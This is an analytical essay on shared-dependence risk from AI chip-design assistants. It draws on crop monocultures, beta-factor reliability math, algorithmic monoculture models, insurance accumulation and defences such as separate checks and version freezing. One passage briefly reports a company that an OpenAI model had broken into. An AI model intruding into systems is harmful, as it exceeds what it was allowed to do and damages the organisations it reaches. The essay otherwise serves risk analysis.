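The weakness had been visible in the Philippines for more than a decade. Breeders there saw the fungus damage hybrids with American Texas-cytoplasm parents as early as 1957, and they published reports in 1962 and 1965. In 1963 Hooker's American group compared infected plants of the same lines with and without Texas cytoplasm. They found no difference, so they never published the result. According to Doyle, the test missed the weakness because the group used American strains of the fungus, which did not include race T. Donald Duvick of Pioneer, the largest seed company, suggested that the Philippine climate had weakened the plants.

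Chip verification engineers will recognise Hooker's mistake. The test was careful but left out the one input that triggered the fault, and the clean result made a real report from the field look like a local oddity.

More warning signs appeared as the epidemic approached. *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (UW–Madison Plant Pathology, 2025) describes Wisconsin trials showing that Texas-cytoplasm lines were also susceptible to yellow leaf blight, which is caused by a different fungus. Funk Brothers, an Illinois seed company, noticed in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable and went back to an older kind. Hooker's group isolated race T in September 1969, after companies had harvested the seed for 1970. The paper with Hooker's warning appeared in August 1970, in the middle of the epidemic.

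Scientists still disagree about blame for the epidemic. The official account, the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), blamed uniformity: "Whatever made one plant susceptible made them all susceptible" (quoted in Doyle). Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, argue that the breeders were unlucky and made no grievous error. They have a point, since almost every known case of disease resistance in crops depended on genes in the nucleus, and nobody had reason to watch the cytoplasm. But even without foreseeing race T, a company could have decided against putting one cytoplasm in nearly all its seed. It would have had to pay for some detasselling each year, which no company wanted to do while its competitors saved the money.

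### How seed companies replaced the trait

Seed companies went back to the old method, hiring crews again and growing extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. Even so, Doyle reports that the new resistant seed was enough for only about 23% of the 1971 crop, while Shike counts enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half. Some farmers paid two or three times the normal price on a black market, and thieves hijacked a truckload. Companies sold the remaining susceptible seed in the cooler, drier states that the blight had mostly missed.

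The 1971 harvest set a record, but the change of seed was not the main reason. Bauer, who worked on a project tracking the disease that summer, found at least slight infection on more than half of the Corn Belt's acreage and credits cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August for keeping the disease mild. By 1972 the companies had enough resistant seed for everyone. Recovery therefore took two growing seasons, with lucky weather in the first. It was that quick only because the companies still had normal parent lines and knew how to detassel corn.

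South Africa withdrew Texas cytoplasm from its breeding programmes after an outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, a review of maize diseases in Africa. In the United States, the wider lesson about uniformity faded. Doyle found that by the mid-1980s six parent lines accounted for 43% of the corn acreage. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) adds that farmers seldom worry about uniformity until they lose a harvest to it, and that the Department of Agriculture had stopped collecting much of the data on who plants what. Outsiders similarly struggle to find out which foundation model was used to design which chip.

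### Potatoes and bananas

Ireland's potato famine shows why the percentage of a crop lost is a poor measure of harm. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of other potatoes, so all plants of one variety are copies. The Irish poor relied heavily on one variety, the Lumper, because it gave large crops on bad land. In the years after blight arrived in 1845, about a million people died and at least another million emigrated. Yet Sidik reports in *next pandemic could strike crops not people* that the American corn blight of 1970 destroyed more calories. Americans fed most of their corn to animals and had grain in storage. The Irish poor had no affordable substitute for potatoes, and British policy made the famine worse.

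Breeders later gave potatoes single blight-resistance genes, but new forms of the disease overcame at least some of these varieties. Wheat breeders did better by putting several resistance genes into each plant. According to the National Research Council's 1993 review, there had been no widespread epidemic of wheat stem rust in the United States since the late 1950s.

The banana industry has twice relied on one variety. Until the 1950s exporters grew mostly Gros Michel, which travelled well and ripened evenly. A soil fungus that causes Panama disease destroyed one plantation after another, and by the 1960s exporters had moved to Cavendish, which resisted that strain. Cavendish plants are also copies of one another, and they now supply nearly all exported bananas. A newer strain, Tropical Race 4, kills them. It spread through Asia, and Colombia confirmed its presence in 2019. Growers can't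 simply replant, because the fungus survives in the soil for decades. When Anthropic's Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026, customers were similarly tempted to move together to the next most convenient model.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

*Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (Zhu et al., *Nature*, 2000) describes a large experiment in deliberate crop variety in the Chinese province of Yunnan, where farmers mixed two kinds of rice. The experiment covered all the rice fields in five townships (812 hectares) in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in ten townships in 1999. One kind was glutinous rice, which sells for a high price but suffers badly from rice blast, a fungal disease. The other was hybrid rice, which resists the local strains of the fungus better. Farmers planted single rows of glutinous rice between groups of four hybrid rows, and grew each kind alone in small plots for comparison.

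| | Grown alone | Grown in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity of blast on glutinous rice | 20% | 1% |
| Average severity of blast on hybrid rice | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Yield of each glutinous plant | Baseline | 89% higher |
| Land needed for the same total harvest | 1.18 hectares | 1 hectare |

The harvest from a hectare planted with both hybrid and glutinous rice was worth 14% more than that from a hectare of hybrid rice alone and 40% more than that from a hectare of glutinous rice alone. By the end of the second year, the farmers no longer sprayed against rice blast.

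Variety in resistance was only part of the explanation. Glutinous plants are taller than the hybrids, so in a mixture their tops stood in drier, sunnier air, where the fungus grows less well. They also faced less competition for light, which may account for some of the extra yield. Still, the study shows that mixing can pay for itself in an ordinary farming district. The extra work was modest because farmers could still plant and harvest by hand, row by row. A second design tool gives chip firms no benefit equivalent to the taller plants, and it usually means extra licences, training and testing.

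### Epidemics multiply and design errors do not

Mixing resistant plants into a crop works so well against disease because infection passes from plant to plant. Suppose each sick plant infects three others in ten days if all its neighbours are susceptible. After 90 days, one sick plant has led to 3⁹ = 19,683 new infections in the ninth generation alone. If half of the neighbours are resistant, each sick plant infects 1.5 others, and the ninth generation has 1.5⁹, or about 38, new infections, which is 512 times fewer. If fewer than a third of the neighbours are susceptible, the disease dies out.

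In real fields, spores also blow in from elsewhere, and an epidemic slows as healthy leaves run out. In 1971 some Corn Belt farmers received seed that was supposedly half resistant, and one told a reporter that the healthy half was nowhere to be found.

A design error does not spread from one finished chip to another. If ten firms use one assistant, a flaw in it can reach all ten. If five of them switch to another assistant, the flaw can reach only five, and the second assistant has flaws of its own. The switch halves the size of the largest failure, but may not reduce the expected number of defective designs. The rice experiment is therefore weak support for adding a second design vendor, because its result depends on contagion. The comparison fits malicious code better, because a worm spreads from machine to machine.

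Diseases also adapt to whatever is common. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* compares the corn epidemic with Victoria blight, which struck American oats in the 1940s. In both crops, the epidemic came within 30 years of breeders introducing the trait that made the plants vulnerable. The oat trait had been popular because it protected against another disease, crown rust. Human attackers adapt similarly, but faster. If most firms rely on one assistant, attackers have good reason to study its tendencies.

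Popularity does not attract accidental errors in this way. Such errors do not adapt to get past tests, and once fixed, they stay fixed unless a later change brings them back. Popularity may even help, since a tool with a thousand customers has more people to notice its faults than a tool with ten. But users must be able to notice the fault. Millions of people used Infineon's keys for years, and using them gave no sign that anything was wrong.

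The corn case is only partly a story of a fungus adapting to a crop. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the genes for race T's toxin in ancestral species, which suggests that the genes are much older than hybrid corn. The fungus that causes yellow leaf blight, which makes a similar toxin, appeared at about the same time as race T. Breeders had built a hidden weakness into the crop, and it did no harm until a fungus with such a toxin infected the corn. In that respect Texas cytoplasm resembles a chip flaw that appears only under a rare combination of inputs, and the analogy with accidental design errors is stronger than the biology of epidemics suggests.

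### Replacing seed and replacing chips

Corn farmers buy new seed every year. By autumn 1970 they had harvested or ploughed under every vulnerable plant and only had to choose what to sow next. Chips and control systems stay in service much longer. The average American car is more than twelve years old, and industrial plants often keep the same control equipment for decades. Suppose an assistant puts a flaw into brake chips for three years before anyone finds it, and cars last 15 years. If the industry immediately stops making the chips but does not recall them, the last affected cars will leave the road 15 years later. Even a simple fix can be slow to spread. Debian's users could easily make new keys, but nearly a third of the affected servers still had weak ones after six months.

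Although chips with a shared defect are slow to replace, their failures may come years apart, so the first can warn the other owners. By contrast, the cornfields in a region failed together because they met the same weather and spores in the same weeks. Estonia was lucky to get an early warning, because researchers rather than criminals found the flaw and the government could act before anyone had misused it. Such a warning is useful only if somebody realises that the other products share the cause.

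A vendor can also repair a shared tool once for everyone, as with the timing tools that TSMC certifies. When Hooker's group and others identified the cause of the blight, every seed company could use the answer. Likewise, if one chip firm reports a fault to the assistant's vendor and the vendor tells its other customers, everyone who uses the assistant could benefit. A vendor can act quickly when a fault is obvious, as CrowdStrike did when it withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes.

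Customers who finished designs before the correction need a test like the one for Infineon's keys, which let any owner check a key without the manufacturer's help. For a faulty memory buffer, the test could be a short simulation with the exact timing that loses data, or an assertion that engineers can run on old circuit code. The vendor could write it once and send it to every customer. It would still miss chips whose designers no longer have the code in a usable form, or never knew that an assistant had written it.

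## Estimating the loss to a whole industry

An insurer pricing policies for chip makers needs to know how often a shared defect is likely to occur and how much it would cost. Nuclear and process engineers have a standard method for estimating the frequency, because they faced the same problem with pumps and valves.

### The beta factor

Suppose a plant has two identical emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, the pumps would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed dividing each pump's failures into those that affect only that pump and those with a shared cause that disables every pump at once. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a pump's failures that have a shared cause. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each pump's failures are shared, so the pumps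 fail together about once in 1,000 attempts.

A third pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all three once in 1,000 attempts. All three would fail from separate causes less than once in a million attempts. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains that the method assumes a common cause disables every component in the group, and that it ignores independent failures that coincide.

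Engineers estimate β by counting failures. Suppose the records for many pairs of pumps show 36 failures of one pump alone and 2 occasions when a shared cause stopped both. That makes 40 pump failures, 4 of them shared, so β is 4/40 = 0.1. For pairs, the formula is:

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of single failures and n₂ the number of double failures. For larger groups, nuclear analysts usually prefer alpha factors, which give the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. In the same records, 2 of the 38 events involved both pumps, so the alpha factor for double failures is only 5.3%.

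Engineers without enough failure records can estimate β with a checklist. In the one from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, engineers score precautions such as physical separation and different designs, and the total corresponds to a β of 1 to 10% for sensors and valves or 0.5 to 5% for the logic between them. Nuclear analysts have often used 10% as a starting value. Firms that use the same design assistant would score few points for different designs, so 10% may be too low for them.

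### Twenty firms with a 5% chance each

The same method works if firms take the place of pumps. Suppose twenty firms design similar chips, and each has a 5% chance a year of selling one with a serious defect. On average, one firm a year has a defect. If the causes are independent, the chance that exactly ten firms have one in the same year is:

184,756 × 0.05¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰

The first number is how many ways there are to choose ten firms from twenty. Adding the chances for eleven through twenty firms gives about 1 in 90 million for ten or more.

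If β is 0.1, a tenth of each firm's 5% annual chance of a defect comes from a shared cause that affects all twenty firms. That cause has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of occurring each year, so the chance that ten or more firms have a defect is at least 1 in 200. The average number of firms with a defect is still about one a year.

Now suppose all twenty adopt a design assistant that halves the defect rate to 2.5% but raises β to 0.4. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.025 = 1% a year.

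| | Independent causes | Some shared causes | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's yearly chance of a defect | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected number of firms with a defect | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that no firm has a defect | 36% | 40% | 73% |
| Chance that ten or more firms have one | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |

The assistant makes a typical year better and the worst year more likely.

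β can rise without shared defects becoming more common. Suppose the assistant cut individual defects from 4.5% to 2% and left shared defects at 0.5%. The total defect rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and β would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. An analyst should therefore compare β multiplied by the total defect rate. In the table, that product doubles.

The calculation also assumes that a shared flaw reaches every firm, which is unlikely with an AI assistant. Suppose each firm's shared risk stays at 1% a year, but a flaw reaches each firm with a probability of one half. Such flaws must then occur every 50 years instead of every 100, and the chance of ten or more defective firms is about 1 in 80. If the probability is one quarter and flaws occur every 25 years, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,300. The chance of a large loss therefore depends heavily on how far a typical flaw spreads, which β does not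 measure.

### When the trade is worth making

If every defect cost the same whether or not other firms had one, the assistant would be a clear improvement, because it halves the expected loss. To allow for simultaneous defects costing more, call the cost of an isolated defect 1 and the cost per firm of a shared defect m. For N firms with a defect rate of p, the approximate formula is:

expected yearly loss = N × p × (1 − β + β × m)

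This gives 0.9 + 0.1m without the assistant and 0.3 + 0.2m with it. The two are equal when m is 6, so the assistant is worth adopting if a shared defect costs each firm less than six times as much as an isolated one.

Limited repair capacity can push m past 6. A firm with a defective chip needs a corrected design, time at a factory and people to replace the parts. Suppose the industry can do this for one firm a month, and each affected firm loses 1 unit for every month until its own repair is complete. A single affected firm loses 1. Twenty firms lose 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 20 = 210, or 10.5 each. If the industry can repair several firms a month, the queue is shorter:

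| Firms repaired per month | Loss if all twenty have the defect | Expected yearly loss without the assistant | Expected yearly loss with it | Highest β at which the assistant pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Any |
| 4 | 60 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 210 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 0.31 |

The last column can help an analyst who does not know β. If the industry can repair four firms a month, using the assistant would be the better choice even at a pessimistic guess of 0.5 for β. If it can repair only one, the decision depends on whether β is above or below about 0.3, and nobody has measured β that closely.

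Running out of substitutes has a similar effect. Suppose each of the twenty firms can raise its output by 10%. If one firm stops selling, the other nineteen can add 1.9 firms' worth of chips, so customers lose nothing. If ten stop, the others can replace only one firm's output, and customers lose nine firms' worth. If all twenty stop, customers lose the entire supply. Customers would hardly notice isolated defects, so an assistant that prevents isolated defects but makes shared ones more likely would leave them worse off, even if it saves the firms money. Stocks of spare parts would delay the shortage, unless the spares have the same defect.

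Some costs grow more slowly than the number of firms. Twenty firms with the same defect need only one diagnosis and can probably use much the same correction. If the defect appears years apart in different products, the repairs may also be spread out enough to avoid a queue. The multiplier m could be below 1 for a flaw that software on the chip can work around, but far above 6 for one that requires a new chip in every car.

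*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a Cambridge student's prize essay, reports a similar trade-off inside a single organisation. In a simulation of 200 employees who use AI, average errors fell by 38% while the worst quarterly losses rose by 56%. The simulation assumes that the AI becomes less reliable in the quarters when errors cost most, and that these make up 8% of all quarters. The percentages depend largely on these assumptions, so they are an illustration and not a forecast.

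### Why each firm's sensible choice can hurt the industry

In the case with one repair a month, each firm has a good reason to adopt the assistant, because its own chance of a defect falls from 5% to 2.5%. If customers bear most of the loss from waiting for repairs, each firm has little reason to consider the queue. But when all twenty firms adopt the assistant, the expected loss rises from 1.95 to 2.40.

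*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the same gap in general terms. Each adopter treats the level of systemic risk as given and ignores its own small contribution, so total AI use ends up higher than is best for society. Fear of falling behind competitors increases use further.

The best-known model of this problem, from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

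Their theorem needs two conditions:

1. When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. This gives the firm that chooses second a reason to want its own list.
2. The firm that chooses second does better on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a rival with a better ranking is more likely to have taken the best person.

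Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to human judgment whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better if both used people.

The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the evaluators and improves it gradually. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But by the second condition, a firm using its own evaluator would do better if its rival also used a less accurate human evaluator instead of the algorithm. So at that point both firms are worse off with the algorithm than if neither had it. If the algorithm then improves slightly, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, though both would still be better off if neither had it. Economists compare this with Braess's paradox,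 in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

A shared ranking can lower the average quality of hires even without a sudden failure. The loss is usually small and depends on the details. In one example with three candidates, it was about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, everyone gains from it. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing the ranking makes no difference.

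### Objections to the hiring model

Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that the danger is smaller than many people believe. The paper points out that the 2021 model gives human evaluators independent errors, while real recruiters share biases and information. Separate algorithms also learn from overlapping data. The alternative to a shared tool is therefore less diverse than the model suggests, as the tests of AI models from different companies also indicate.

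Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one shared tool could combine several algorithms. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. A shared tool that averaged every firm's estimates chose better candidates than the other tools did. Separate tools did almost as well, and an ordinary shared tool did somewhat worse. They doubt that building such a combined tool is always practical. In chip design, a combined assistant would probably make fewer mistakes than any of its parts, but its remaining mistakes would still reach all its users.

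The 2021 paper left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), co-written by Robert Kleinberg rather than the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper, proves that when each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. If other firms have already taken people worth at least half of the best total, the actual hires are worth at least that much. Otherwise, firms could switch to the ranking they would use in the best arrangement. Since they have already chosen the rankings that suit them best, their actual hires must be worth at least what they would get by switching.

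That bound is less reassuring for design tools. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value, but a defective brake chip does far more harm than no chip. The proof also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The 2026 paper shows that the loss can grow without limit when this second assumption fails, as it does when every user of an assistant shares a blind spot.

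The hiring model also fits chip design poorly, because two firms can use the same correct circuit but cannot hire the same person. It would better fit an assistant that recommends the same scarce part to every customer, so that they all compete for one supplier's stock. Its lesson for shared defects is that each firm can choose well for itself and still leave the group worse off. An estimate of the loss has to use repair costs and available substitutes, not the hiring results.

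### How insurers treat the same exposure

When many customers make claims because of the same event, insurers call it accumulation. Suppose one insurer covers all twenty chip firms and pays $100 million for each serious defect. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If defects have independent causes, the insurer needs enough for four claims, or $400 million. With the shared assistant, it needs enough for twenty claims, or $2 billion, even though its average annual claims fall from $100 million to $50 million.

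If investors want a 6% annual return on the capital needed beyond average claims, the insurer must collect about $118 million a year in the independent case and $167 million with the assistant. The firms would pay more for insurance with the assistant, even though they had half as many defects. An insurer with many unrelated customers could add a smaller charge for capital, because it could use the same capital for other risks.

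Real insurers have little to base such prices on. The Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) lists reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of accumulation risk. According to Reinsurance News, the full report warns that AI outages could spread losses through supply chains and across insurance portfolios, and says that data on past losses are still very limited.

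Insurers' responses in 2026 have been mixed. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. Cueto notes that Reuters found the same month that QBE, MSIG, Beazley and others were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most policies don't mention AI. This omission could cause disputes over a chip defect, because the chip firm might claim under its policy for professional mistakes while the carmaker claimed under its policy for recalls.

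John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion would cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His point is fair, though he has an interest in the matter because brokers make money by arranging cover. If an assistant helped design one of a chip's hundred blocks, it isn't obvious whether an AI exclusion would apply to a fault in another block.

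Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the US government should help build a market for AI insurance because insurance would speed up adoption. The twenty-firm example suggests that this insurance would encourage every firm to adopt the same tool if its price left out accumulation. Including accumulation in the price would give each firm a reason to consider the risk to the group.

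The largest losses may be too big for private insurers to cover. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers suggest that governments may need to share the cost of especially large losses, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters. They also list early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable, such as rising premiums, lower coverage limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements.

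### How financial supervisors treat it

Financial supervisors started worrying about banks relying on the same models before engineers started worrying about shared design assistants. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a common weakness in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers that they would oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is AI models.

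Britain has a similar regime, which will bring designated suppliers partly under financial regulation, with duties like those of regulated firms. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which describes the regime, adds that supervisors designed their tools for system-wide risk to address human failures, not failures that arise when AI agents interact.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) puts this concern in mathematical terms. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper gives only their own preliminary views. They calculate the expected harm from one AI agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm reaches. They prove that if many agents run on one foundation model, part of the worst-case loss remains no matter how many agents there are. Similarly, under the beta-factor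 method, adding a third or fourth pump does not remove the risk of a shared failure.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this remaining loss and that only prevention, such as limits on shared dependence, can. The conclusion about monitoring rests partly on their assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action. That assumption may hold for a payment that an agent sends in milliseconds, but it is too strong for chip design, where months of checks come between an agent's proposal and the finished product. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting the model to real data the central open problem.

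Ross and colleagues found in a trading experiment that capable models behave alike. They want supervisors to measure how similarly groups of AI models behave, in addition to testing each model, but no supervisor has that job in chip design.

### The missing numbers

Almost every input in the twenty-firm example is invented, because the real values for AI design tools are unknown.

| Input | Best available evidence | Data that would supply it |
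|---|---|---|
| Defect rate with and without an assistant | Surveys of how often the first silicon works, which do not separate designs by AI use | Defects per finished design, with a record of what the assistant did |
| β | Laboratory tests in which models make the same mistakes | Causes of defects, compared across firms |
| How many firms one flaw reaches | Tests of repeated weaknesses in web code | Vendors' records of which customers received the faulty output |
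| Cost of simultaneous defects | A few disasters in software and farming | Factory capacity, stocks of spare chips and the length of past recalls |
| Who uses which model | Vendors' announcements | Dependency maps that many firms give to one trusted collector |

The nuclear industry shows how firms could fill the second row. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of shared failures at American plants. Staff read reports of equipment failures, pick out events with a common cause, record them in a standard form and estimate the parameters. An event counts only if one shared cause makes at least two components fail or become seriously deficient within a limited time, and the fault lies in the components themselves. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) extended the estimates with data through 2020. *Dependent and Common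 Cause Failures* (Signoret and Leroy, 2020) emphasises that operators in several countries need to pool such data, because no single operator sees enough shared failures.

Chip firms would need to change the rule about time, since the same design flaw may surface in two products years apart. They would also have to agree on what counts as the same fault. Two chips may lose data in similar circumstances for unrelated reasons, while one misread sentence in a standard could produce faults that look different. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the circuit code, which competing firms keep secret, so a manufacturer or an independent laboratory might have to do it.

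Estimating the chance of a shared defect by waiting for one to reach customers would take too long. If the yearly chance is 1%, as in the example with the assistant, an industry has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one. It would need about 300 years without a shared defect to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%. Counting individual defects gives evidence faster, but that evidence is still weak. If an industry has had twenty defects and none was shared, β could still be as high as 14%.

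Faults that engineers find before sale are much more common, and most new chips need at least one corrected version. Firms could record each such fault, its cause, and the model version that wrote the circuit or its tests. Analysts who pooled these records might have hundreds of cases within a year or two. The resulting β would describe faults before the final checks. If those checks remove individual mistakes more easily than shared ones, β would probably be higher for finished products. Firms could later check whether the faults that customers found were shared more often than the ones engineers had caught.

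## Choosing what to keep separate

Firms have to choose their defences before anyone has measured how often design assistants cause shared defects. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity, or doing one job in several different ways, as protection against uncertainty. Engineers use more of it when they are less certain or when a failure would be worse. No firm can afford to do everything twice, so it has to pick the few steps where separate work helps most.

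### Sharing the assistant but not the check

In the twenty-firm example, there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in the shared assistant puts the same defect into all twenty designs. When that happens, if a final check misses the defect 20% of the time, an average of 20 × 0.2 = 4 firms sell the defective chip. The chance of a mass failure, however, depends on whether the firms share the check.

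| Final check | Average number of firms that sell the defect if the flaw occurs | Yearly chance that ten or more firms sell it |
|---|---|---|
| None that could find the defect | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| One checker for all twenty firms | 4 | 1 in 500 |
| Twenty separate checks | 4 | About 1 in 38,000 |

A shared checker either catches the defect at every firm or misses it at every firm. With separate checks, the same flaw causes a few scattered failures, even though every firm still uses the same assistant. The last row is too optimistic, because a defect that one firm's check misses is probably hard for the others to find as well. Separate checks also have to be reliable. If each one misses the defect half the time, the chance of ten or more failures is about 1 in 170, slightly higher than the 1 in 200 for a single shared checker with the same miss rate.

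### Defences inside one firm

Clarifying the specification is the easiest way to guard against errors that models share. Most of the shared errors that Ron and colleagues found came from the specification, which a second assistant would also have worked from. A firm can ask two engineers to independently write down what the circuit should do in awkward cases, such as when a pressure signal drops for one cycle. If their answers differ, the specification's author rewrites the unclear sentence. If the sentence comes from a public standard, the firm can report it to the standards body, which can fix it for everyone. The exercise takes a few days per block. Several AI models can do it at almost no cost, but comparing their answers won't reveal a problem with a sentence that they all misread in the same way.

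The final check needs expected answers that did not come from the assistant. This protects against both the assistant's learned habits and tampering with the model, since either can produce a circuit that departs from the requirement. Hand-written checks take engineers' time, so a firm should reserve them for functions whose failure could injure someone or could not be fixed in software after sale. The evidence comes from experiments with planted bugs, not from commercial projects.

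Freezing the model version during a project protects against faulty updates, just as a fixed older version protected some firms from the LiteLLM malware in March. Freezing also reduces the number of firms that can have the same defect at once. Suppose a vendor replaces its model every three months and one version has a fault the others don't. If all twenty firms in an industry update automatically, all twenty use the faulty version for three months. If each firm freezes its version for an 18-month project and the firms start at different times, only three or four use the faulty version, but they keep it for 18 months. The total exposure is 60 firm-months either way.

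The frozen set has to include the model, the agent, and the agent's standing instructions and settings. A firm gives up improvements and security fixes while the set is frozen, so it might allow a change at a project milestone after rerunning its own old tasks on the new version. A firm that uses a cloud service also needs the vendor to keep the old version available. *Generative AI in Software Development* (2026), a report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and security databases, lists the retirement of old versions among the risks of relying on a few model companies, alongside outages, price changes and geopolitical events.

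Recording which model produced each part doesn't prevent faults, but it helps a firm know where to look after someone finds one. Ron and colleagues could sort failures by origin because they had saved the exact agent, model and language for each of their 69 runs. The dependency map lists such details for a whole project, but a chip firm needs them for each block, along with the name of the engineer who approved it. If the vendor announces that one version mishandled a memory command, the firm might have to recheck six blocks instead of three hundred.

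The agent can write most of this record automatically, so creating it takes little work. Keeping it is harder, because it must last as long as the product and be carried over when engineers copy a block into a later chip. A carmaker that can't tell which of its chips have a defect may have to recall them all, which is a reason to keep the record even though lawyers may object that it would help a claimant.

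Staff who can work without the assistant protect a firm against suddenly losing it, as happened in the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026. US senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers might now avoid building American models into critical work. They also described a company that an OpenAI model had broken into, which had to rely on a Chinese model because an American one refused too many of its requests. An assistant from the same country with similar restrictions may therefore be a poor backup. eu-LISA suggests running models locally where security demands it, but notes that the firm must then pay for hardware and take responsibility for security itself.

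People can lose skills even if the tool remains available. eu-LISA warns that heavy use of assistants may erode programmers' skills, and that firms may stop training juniors if AI does the juniors' work. Seed companies needed their old detasselling skills after the 1970 blight. A chip firm can keep its skills by having a team design and check one block a year without an assistant. If unassisted work takes three times as long and the team does 2% of the project this way, the project needs 4% more labour. This work also produces the human-made versions needed to test for joint failures.

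### Defences that only a vendor can provide

A vendor can release a new model to a few customers first, so that a bad update does not reach everyone. CrowdStrike now does this, but a wrong circuit is harder to notice than a crash. If a fault affects one block in 1,000, the first customers must generate about 3,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of producing even one example, and then someone has to notice it. The vendor can find faults sooner by collecting quick signals, such as the share of new blocks that fail their first simulation. Releasing in stages also means that other customers wait longer for improvements.

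Regression tests rerun the assistant on old tasks with known answers every time the vendor changes something. If the vendor adds a test for each fault that customers report, the tests will catch those faults when they return, but not new kinds. Chip firms will rarely hand over their designs, so the vendor could instead send customers the test program to run on their own past designs, and they would return only the number of passes and failures. Old tasks also stop being useful as tests once they enter a model's training data.

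Prompt notice of known faults limits the damage from every route if customers have kept records to search. A vendor has reason to stay quiet because admitting a fault invites claims, so the contract should set a deadline for notice. It should also require the vendor to supply a test for the fault where possible, like the one for Infineon's keys.

### Pooling reports of faults

Competitors can find a shared defect much faster together than alone. Suppose ten firms sell chips with the same defect, and each has a 10% chance of finding it in the first year through its own tests and customers. If the firms report what they find, the chance that at least one of them warns the others is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The reports must name the model version or the shared standard behind the fault, or the other nine firms won't know it concerns them.

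Firms will hesitate to show their mistakes to competitors. American aviation has dealt with a similar reluctance for decades through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which removes names from pilots' and controllers' reports before sharing them. A version for the chip industry would need a trusted host and steady funding. It should also accept reports of faults that firms caught before sale, which are less embarrassing to disclose.

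### How nuclear regulators plan for shared design flaws

Nuclear regulators have the longest experience with this problem. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor makers to examine their designs for common-mode failures, and in 1993 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), approved a four-point policy for digital systems. The policy combines diversity with defence in depth, several layers of protection that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed.

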